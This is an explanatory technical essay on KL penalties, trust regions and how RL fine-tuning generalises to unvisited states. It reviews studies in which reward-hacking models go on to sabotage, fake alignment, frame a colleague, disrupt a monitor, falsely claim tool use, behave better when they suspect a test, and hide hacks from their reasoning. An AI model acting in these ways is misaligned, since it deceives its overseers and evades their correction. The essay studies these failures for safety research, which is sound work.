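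The same breadth can also help repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which almost eliminated the malicious answers. Training it instead on correct health advice, an unrelated field, brought the misalignment score down to 0.5%. So a bad disposition outside the training prompts doesn't always persist. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining in a different field can leave part of the original fault in place.

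### Passing one test and failing another

Rewarding a model for insecure code or wrong advice is artificial. A more realistic cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on the 44 questions. But on other tests, it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks when this helped with its task. A comparison model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader did both less often.

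MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in the company's real training environments led to much broader misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe the results as strong and consistent, and say they included sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors, and pretended alignment. They list three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The benefit of variety makes sense if safety training mainly affects behaviour in situations similar to its prompts.

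Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training environments, so other groups tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming tasks with three built-in loopholes. They used a relative of PPO that also clips ratios. In one setting, the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour in that setting for the four runs that learned to hack.

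| Run | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model acts as a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has the means to fabricate a violation. The model from the first Olmo 7B run showed little misalignment on open-ended questions, but it framed its colleague in about two thirds of cases in this test. Hacking doesn't fully account for these rates, since the small Olmo model also drifted slightly toward misalignment in a control run without loopholes. But they show how strongly a finding can depend on the situation testers choose.

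Whether a situation looks like a test can also affect a model's behaviour. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the system prompt of a misaligned Olmo 32B model. Sentences suggesting an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than sentences asking it to act well. The differences were small and the researchers aren't confident in them. If the effect is real, recognisable tests would underestimate the problem, because the model behaves worst in situations that don't look like tests.

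### Did a KL penalty make a difference?

Golechha and colleagues also varied the strength $\beta$ of the penalty toward the starting model. In these runs, the prompts described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. Olmo 7B had an average misalignment rate of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with $\beta = 0.02$. The rate for framing a colleague was 18% in both runs.

The penalty doesn't cover the trading assistant's emails, so this result is unsurprising. It is also weak evidence, because it compares individual runs at low rates of misalignment. Stronger penalties made the models slower to learn hacking, and Golechha and colleagues expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty. Both can be true if a penalty delays hacking but does little to limit its effects once the model has learned it.

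As a side effect, the penalty may have made hacks harder to notice from the model's written reasoning. In two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in $\beta$, the models hacked at similar rates, but with the penalty, the reasoning more often described an honest solution before the model submitted a hack. The researchers don't claim that this holds generally, because they tried it in only a few runs.

Removing the KL penalty doesn't by itself cause misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B without the penalty and without documents about hacking. Both models learned to hack, including in some programming environments they hadn't seen in training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except on one test that the original Kimi already sometimes failed. Even when a prompt called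 reward hacking a sign of a broken model, the model learned to ignore the prompt and showed no broader misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of separate hacks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. The training environments required many different hacks, which may have kept the models from learning a single habit that applied everywhere. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Both models could become misaligned, since supervised training on bad examples made them so.

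*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Misalignment clearly rose as the model began to hack, and there was no such rise in runs in which the model never learned to hack. The whole training run took only 24 steps, so a team that tested once every 50 steps would have seen the model only before and after the change.

Their main experiment shows that tests before training may not predict what training will do. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then approved of hacking when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own answers. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that weren't trained on the documents. An inoculation prompt, which put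 much the same message into the training prompts, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. The study doesn't isolate the effect of a KL limit.

The inoculation result is relevant to the theory because a prompt is part of the state. Two models can learn the same hacks for the same reward but generalise differently because they learned them in different contexts. Inoculation isn't reliable, though. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the highest misalignment on two of the tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

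### What does reward reinforce?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not assume a trained agent seeks reward. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so what the agent pursues depends on which computations those were.

This matches the policy-gradient formula, in which the advantage only scales the gradient for the sampled action. It also fits the CoinRun result. The policy ran through the wall, away from the place where the critic's reward estimate was highest, so it wasn't simply maximizing that estimate.

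On this account, computations that never run during training should stay as they were. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, and for these the prediction can be exactly true. If such a neuron outputs zero for every state in the batch, the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero. Suppose one of these neurons responds only to glass and makes the robot keep driving. Training in a building without glass will not change that neuron, so the robot will keep the bad habit.

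But a computation can stay the same while the behaviour it supports changes. Suppose the glass neuron instead adds 3 to the logit for stopping, and a general tendency toward caution, which is active everywhere, adds 0. The robot then stops at the glass door 95% of the time. Training in a building where caution wastes time lowers the general tendency's contribution to −5. The glass neuron still adds 3, but the total is now −2, so the robot stops only 12% of the time.

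The prediction is even weaker in practice. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, including those of inactive neurons, and the Adam optimiser can keep moving a weight for a while after its gradient falls to zero.

The bigger difficulty is that we rarely know in advance which computations ran. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" would both have led to reward. When a model gives bad advice about cars, it may use a narrow set of false facts or a general malicious persona. The account fits OpenAI's broad misalignment result if the persona was active, and it fits Yudelson and Ivanov's narrow result if only specific tricks were. Because it fits both outcomes equally well, we can't use it to predict either one without looking inside the network.

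A model's internal features can sometimes give early warning of misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into the training of GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Larger shares of bad data also raised the score. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already found the misbehaviour associated with it.

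### Retraining on what happens in use

One reply is that training can continue after a system is deployed. Once the robot works in the hospital, its encounters with glass doors can enter the next training batch, so states that had occurred only in deployment become part of training. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano builds on this to argue that changes in the kinds of situation a system meets are manageable if no small set of decisions matters much.

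Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, of at most the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then about $\rho k/\sqrt T$, which shrinks the longer the system is in use. Suppose a bad decision loses at most one parcel and retraining takes 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the average loss falls to a hundredth of a parcel after $10^{10}$ decisions. The robot will break some glass in its first weeks, but it will learn, and the total loss will be small compared with the value of its work.

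Here the loose limit on rare states is an advantage, because it lets the robot correct its behaviour at glass doors quickly.

The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The $\sqrt T$ guarantee applies to convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice and knows of no experiments that contradict this. Somebody also has to judge the decisions correctly, because retraining on wrong rewards would make the behaviour worse. Finally, the system must be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control before the next update.

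Christiano's argument establishes that the lack of a limit in unvisited states need not be a serious problem if the objective is good and individual mistakes do little harm. He doesn't claim that low stakes make a system safe. A situation can still deteriorate through thousands of small decisions, each too minor to cause alarm and too complicated for people to understand.

### When one failure is too many

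The bound is only useful if $\rho$ is small. If one bad decision can cause a loss equal to a million parcels, by the same calculation it takes $10^{22}$ decisions for the average loss to fall to a hundredth of a parcel. A hospital robot that knocks over a patient's ventilator won't learn from its mistake in time to help that patient.

Christiano described this case in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), where he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. He judges a system first by the probability that any catastrophe occurs, and then by the reward if none does. Good average performance can't compensate for a single catastrophe, and waiting to learn from one in deployment would mean letting it happen. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler similarly says that very capable systems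 could do irreparable harm in a small number of actions.

A KL limit gives little protection against rare catastrophic responses, even on the training prompts. Suppose a policy that everyone considers safe produces a catastrophic response with probability one in a billion, and an update may change the policy by at most 0.01 nats of KL over whole responses, which is far stricter than 0.01 per token. If the KL is computed with the old policy first, a single update can still raise the probability of the catastrophic response to about 1%. If it is computed with the new policy first, the update can raise it to about 0.08%, or about 800 in a million responses. A random update within the limit would almost never raise the probability this much, but an update chosen to increase reward might, if the catastrophic response happened to earn a high reward.

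Christiano proposes finding dangerous situations before the system encounters them. He assumes a judge can recognise a catastrophe in a written record of observations and actions, even if those events never happened. Training can then include invented situations. With unlimited computing power, one could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. A competent learner would eventually stop producing catastrophes.

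Nobody can search all environments, so Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second system rewarded for inventing situations in which the agent fails. Before each real episode, the two play a number of rounds. If the adversary wins any of them, the agent trains on the failure and the rounds start again.

This approach moves the difficulty to the adversary and the judge. The adversary might not think of a glass door, or might fail to produce a convincing image of one. The judge may overlook harm when a powerful system's actions look innocent to people, so Christiano thinks the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more capable than the system in training. A comment on the essay adds that some catastrophes may be unavoidable, in which case the judge must assess the agent's decisions and not just the outcome. Christiano saw serious problems with adversarial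 training and didn't expect it to be enough without other techniques.

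## Can the change be limited in states that training does not visit?

Christiano's adversary looks for situations in which the agent fails, and a judge has to recognise each failure. Keeping the agent close to its old behaviour requires no judge, because a program can compare the old and new policies in any state that somebody can present to the network, even if no reward was measured there. The simplest way to extend a trust region is therefore to average the difference between the policies over more states.

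### Adding the glass door to the average

In the three-state example, the natural gradient moved the logit at the hospital's glass door (U) by 4, because U had no weight in the Fisher matrix. Suppose an engineer now photographs a glass door and gives the picture 10% of the weight, which leaves 45% each for the plain corridor A and the corridor with a window B. The gradient still comes only from A and B. The matrix becomes

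$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.225 & 0.0113\\ 0.0113 & 0.0261\end{pmatrix},$$

and with $\delta = 0.01$ the step is $\Delta = (0.288, 0.130)$. The table compares several weights.

| Weight of U | Logit change in U | P(stop) in U | KL in U (nats) | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.0093 |
| 1% | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.0078 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.0075 |

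A weight of 1% reduces the predicted gain by about a fifth. Raising the weight to 10% reduces the gain by only another 3%, and it cuts the change at the door by a further factor of eight.

A short inequality gives the protection in general. Let $\mu(s)$ be the weight of a state in the average and $d(s)$ its frequency in deployment. Then

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}_s \;\le\; \Big(\max_s \frac{d(s)}{\mu(s)}\Big)\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}_s.$$

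If the robot spends 20% of its hospital time at glass doors and 40% in each kind of corridor, the largest ratio is 2, so the average KL in the hospital is at most 0.02. Without the photograph, the ratio is infinite, so the inequality gives no limit.

Protecting one state can also increase the change in another. Suppose B contains a small mirror as well as the window, and a third feature records the share of mirror in the image, which is 0.1 in B. A mirrored lift door has the features $(0,0,1)$. If the average covers only A and B, the pseudoinverse splits the change equally between the glass and mirror parameters, and the logits at the glass door and the mirrored door each move by 2. If the average also includes the glass door, with 10% of the weight, the best step leaves the glass parameter unchanged. The logit at the mirrored door, which the average still leaves out, then moves by 4.2, about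 twice as far as before.

### KL penalties on extra prompts

For a language model, the equivalent of the photograph is a set of prompts from outside the training task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training usually causes emergent misalignment, but they wanted the model to give bad advice only about medicine and behave normally elsewhere. They therefore penalised the KL divergence from the original model on about 300 extra examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers.

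Mixing the 300 examples into the training data didn't help, and slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them much more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Every method involved a trade-off between alignment and learning the task. The two with the best trade-off were the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

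The KL penalty works better than training on the same examples. One reader of the study argued that the two should be nearly equivalent if the original model wrote the answers. They differ clearly when someone else wrote them, because imitation pulls the model towards the wording of the stored answers from the first step, whereas the penalty has no gradient until the model's behaviour on those examples changes.

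The protection depended on how close the extra data were to the behaviour at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisors. Users in the data proposed only correct answers, so the model learned to agree and began to confirm wrong answers too, including some about capital cities and medicine. Extra examples that corrected users about capital cities didn't stop it from confirming wrong divisors, and only examples about divisors did.

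A toy task gave similar results. A model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, and further training then reversed the colours for words such as "happy". Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy on that word and little else, and accuracy on words for negative emotions was the hardest to restore. The model learned from these added words through ordinary training rather than a KL penalty, but a KL penalty on extra prompts also affects other prompts only through shared parameters.

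### A penalty on the training prompts

A penalty computed only on the training data can still affect behaviour on other prompts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with a penalty on the KL from the original model computed on the same data. They compared this with adding harmless examples from a general dataset, equal to 5% of the training data and selected by a method described below. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from a single run.

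| Training data | General: no defence | KL penalty | Selected examples | In domain: no defence | KL penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 52 | 26 | 53 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 23 | 9 | 22 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52 | 36 | 52 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 17 | 7 | 18 |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by 90% to 92%, although it was not applied to any of those questions. This is partly because the model learned less of the bad behaviour, since misalignment in the training domain fell by 31% to 62%. Misalignment on general questions fell by more, so the penalty also reduced how much the behaviour generalised. This is good evidence that limiting change on training prompts can help on other prompts when the same internal features produce the behaviour on both. It doesn't show that change on other prompts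 is bounded, because the result depends on those shared features and the penalty doesn't measure behaviour on the general questions.

The KL penalty also hindered learning on harmless tasks that require unfamiliar behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra problems in which the operator signs exchange meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of them, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty solved 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. A possible reason for the difference is that the model starts with a strong preference for the usual meaning of a plus sign, which is wrong in these algebra problems, and reversing that preference requires a large KL divergence.

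The penalty also has to stay in place. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the penalty.

### The churn penalty

The experiments with extra prompts compare the model with a fixed original, whereas CHAIN, Tang and Berseth's churn penalty, compares the network with its own state one gradient step earlier. At each step, the algorithm draws two separate batches from the agent's experience. It uses the first for ordinary learning and the second to penalise the difference between the network's current outputs and its outputs before the last step. For stochastic policies, this difference can be the KL divergence. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the change made by the next step, but the new parameters don't exist yet, so it applies to the change made by the last one.

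The penalty takes a few lines of code and a second batch at every step. It helped most in large networks. With PPO networks four times the usual width and ten million steps of training, it raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged walking task and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid one, over six runs each.

The second batch comes from the same experience as the first, so the penalty rarely covers states that the agent rarely meets, and it never covers the hospital's door. Because the comparison point moves with the network, a slow drift in one direction adds little to the penalty at any single step.

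Tang and Berseth also argue that the penalty pushes the kernel between different states towards zero, which would make the network behave more like a lookup table. The robot that learned to stop for a cardboard box would then apply less of that lesson when it meets a wheelchair, whether the lesson was good or bad.

### Starting from other states

One can also make the agent visit the extra states and collect rewards there, instead of only adding them to the penalty. Kakade and Langford's more uniform starting states come from a *restart distribution* $\mu$, from which the algorithm can draw the agent's next state. They describe being able to restart this way as a much weaker assumption than knowing how the whole environment works, but a much stronger one than learning from one continuous trip without resets. Restarts are easy for a language model because a state is only text and generation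 can begin from any text.

The *distribution mismatch coefficient* measures whether $\mu$ covers enough. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* defines it as

$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $\rho_{\pi^*}$ its visitation distribution. After $T$ updates, the algorithm of Kakade and Langford falls short of the best return by at most the order of

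$$\frac{D_\infty\,\epsilon_1}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the average error in fitting the values on states drawn according to $\mu$. More updates shrink the second term but not the first. If the best route spends 8% of its time in a lift that $\mu$ covers with a weight of 0.0008, the coefficient is at least 100, and the fitting error counts a hundred times over. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also proves that for methods that use only the plain gradient, some dependence on this coefficient is unavoidable, even with exact gradients.

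In a building with 1,000 distinct states, a uniform $\mu$ keeps the coefficient at or below 1,000. For a language model with $10^{4699}$ possible contexts, a uniform $\mu$ would give no useful bound, and nearly all contexts drawn from it would be gibberish.

The coefficient has the same form as the ratio in the hospital inequality, but a different numerator. To keep it small, $\mu$ only has to cover the states that the best policy visits in the training environment. If the best route avoids the fire door, $\mu$ can leave the door out without making $D_\infty$ large, because the door doesn't affect the best achievable return. Someone who cares about what the robot does at the door needs the deployment frequencies in the numerator, and has to estimate them before deployment.

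TRPO's vine sampling uses restarts for a different purpose: to compare several actions in a state the policy has already reached. Each trial runs briefly with the same random numbers, so that differences in reward come from the actions. For discrete tasks such as the Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that it works well to try every action equally often, including those the policy would seldom choose. The branches reach new states, but the algorithm uses them only to estimate the value of the actions at the branching point. Vine sampling therefore gives better information about states the policy already visits, but adds no other states to the KL average.

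### Searching for the largest difference

Another option is to search for the states in which the old and new policies differ most and add those to the penalty. The search needs only the two networks, so it could cover invented images or prompts for which no environment exists. Each state it found would raise the known lower bound on the maximum KL. But finding nothing wouldn't prove that no large difference exists. The search may also return meaningless images, or states where the policy has changed for the better.

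Kaczér and colleagues apply a related idea to selecting examples from a fixed dataset. They deliberately trained several models to be misaligned. They then scored each example in a large collection of harmless requests by how much worse the misaligned models predicted its answer than the original model did, and kept the examples with the largest gaps. They removed refusals, which scored highly, because training on them made the model less coherent. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the data that the selected examples were meant to defend against.

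Selected examples worked better than random ones. With medical training data, a random 5% left general misalignment at 4.4%, while the selected 5% lowered it to 1.5%. Unlike the KL penalty, the examples still let the model learn the narrow task. The collection only has to be scored once. The method requires someone to know the kind of failure well enough to produce it deliberately, so it helps less against a failure that nobody has seen.

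### A limit built into the policy

A limit could cover every state without anyone listing them if the policy itself enforced it. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a final network layer that does this for policies whose actions follow a normal distribution. The network proposes a mean $m$, and the layer compares it with the old policy's mean in the same state. If the squared distance $D^2$ between them, in units of the old policy's spread, exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, the layer outputs

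$$\tilde m = \frac{m + \omega\, m_{\text{old}}}{1+\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{D}{\sqrt\epsilon} - 1.$$

Suppose that after an update the network outputs a speed at the glass door four standard deviations above the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a value from their experiments, $\omega$ is 22 and the layer reduces the shift to 0.17 standard deviations, which gives a KL of 0.015 nats. A similar projection limits the change in the spread. These limits apply at any door in any building, as long as the layer remains part of the policy.

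The projection layer doesn't remain part of the policy, because its output depends on the old policy, whose own layer depends on the policy before that. After 200 updates, computing each action would require 201 networks. Otto and colleagues therefore add a penalty, computed on states that the policy visited, that trains the network's own output to match the projected output. They acknowledge that in practice they can enforce the limit only in sampled states. In an unvisited state the network has no projected output to match, so the limit doesn't apply there.

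The method works well in the visited states. The mean KL per update stayed almost constant, but fluctuated widely with a basic version of PPO. On a running task, the KL version of the layer reached an average return of 4,255, compared with 2,880 for the full PPO code. On a hopping task, its return was about the same as PPO's.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, brought the projection to language models. For each token in the training data, their method moves the new token probabilities towards the old ones until the KL is within the limit:

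$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)^{\eta/(\eta+1)}\;\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)^{1/(\eta+1)},$$

where $\eta$ is zero if the new policy already satisfies the limit and grows with the size of the violation. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would make this too expensive, so they keep at most 64 tokens per position. On average, 5 to 10 tokens hold 99.999% of the probability.

TROLL trained more stably than clipping and usually scored higher. With GRPO and Qwen3-8B, clipping scored 64% on held-out mathematics problems and TROLL scored 69%. With GSPO, the score collapsed to 0% under clipping and reached 71% under TROLL. But Becker and colleagues also drop the projection when training ends, and they count it as an advantage that the deployed model has no extra overhead. During training, a penalty pulls the raw output towards the projection only for tokens in the batch that violated the limit, so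 nothing limits the change in the deployed model's output in other contexts.

One could keep the projection in use and avoid the growing stack by always projecting towards a single fixed policy. Each decision would then require two networks. In the three-state example, with the starting policy as the fixed one and a limit of 0.01 nats, the robot would stop at the glass door at most 57% of the time, however much training had changed the network. Neither paper proposes this. The drawback is that the same limit would apply at the junction and in every corridor, so the robot could never learn anything that required a larger change. A looser limit would allow more learning, but also more change at the door.

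### Limiting the parameters instead

The remaining approach limits the parameter step and uses a *Lipschitz bound* to work out how far any output can move. Under this bound, a parameter change of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ moves the logit by at most $L\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $L$ is a fixed number. The bound used for the damped steps was of this kind, with the length of the feature vector as $L$.

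In a deep network, a change in one layer passes through all the others. A layer's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch a signal. In a ten-layer network with spectral norms of 2, inputs of length 1 and neurons that never amplify their input, a change of size $c$ in one layer can move the output by up to $2^9c = 512c$, and the same change in all ten can move it by up to about $5{,}120c$. Guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.01 means limiting the logit's movement to 0.283, so $c$ can't exceed 0.000055. With thirty layers, the limit on $c$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$, which is too small for useful learning.

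The bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the change in the previous layer's output as much as it can. Real inputs rarely come close to this, but allowing for it makes the bound hold for every input of the given length. Designers could tighten the bound by keeping every spectral norm near 1, but this would restrict the functions that the network can represent.

A small parameter change can still affect behaviour in many domains. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller parameter change than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain. A cap on the size of the change could therefore favour general misalignment over misalignment in one domain, unless the cap is small enough to prevent both.

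### Choosing the states and the behaviour to keep

All of these methods, except limits on the parameters and a projection that stays in use, depend on someone's choice of states. The engineer has to think of photographing glass doors, and would have needed to think of mirrored doors as well. The experiments on language models suggest that the choice needn't be exact, since examples can protect similar prompts. But it does have to be close, because examples about capital cities failed to protect prompts about divisors.

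Staying near the old policy also preserves its faults. A strong enough KL penalty at the wheelchair would have prevented the robot from applying the useful lesson it learned from the box. At the glass door, using the photograph kept the probability of stopping at 0.53 instead of 0.98, which is worse if stopping is right. An engineer who knows that the robot should stop can train it to do so by attaching a reward to the photograph. A KL penalty is more useful when nobody knows the best action but the old behaviour is known to be acceptable.
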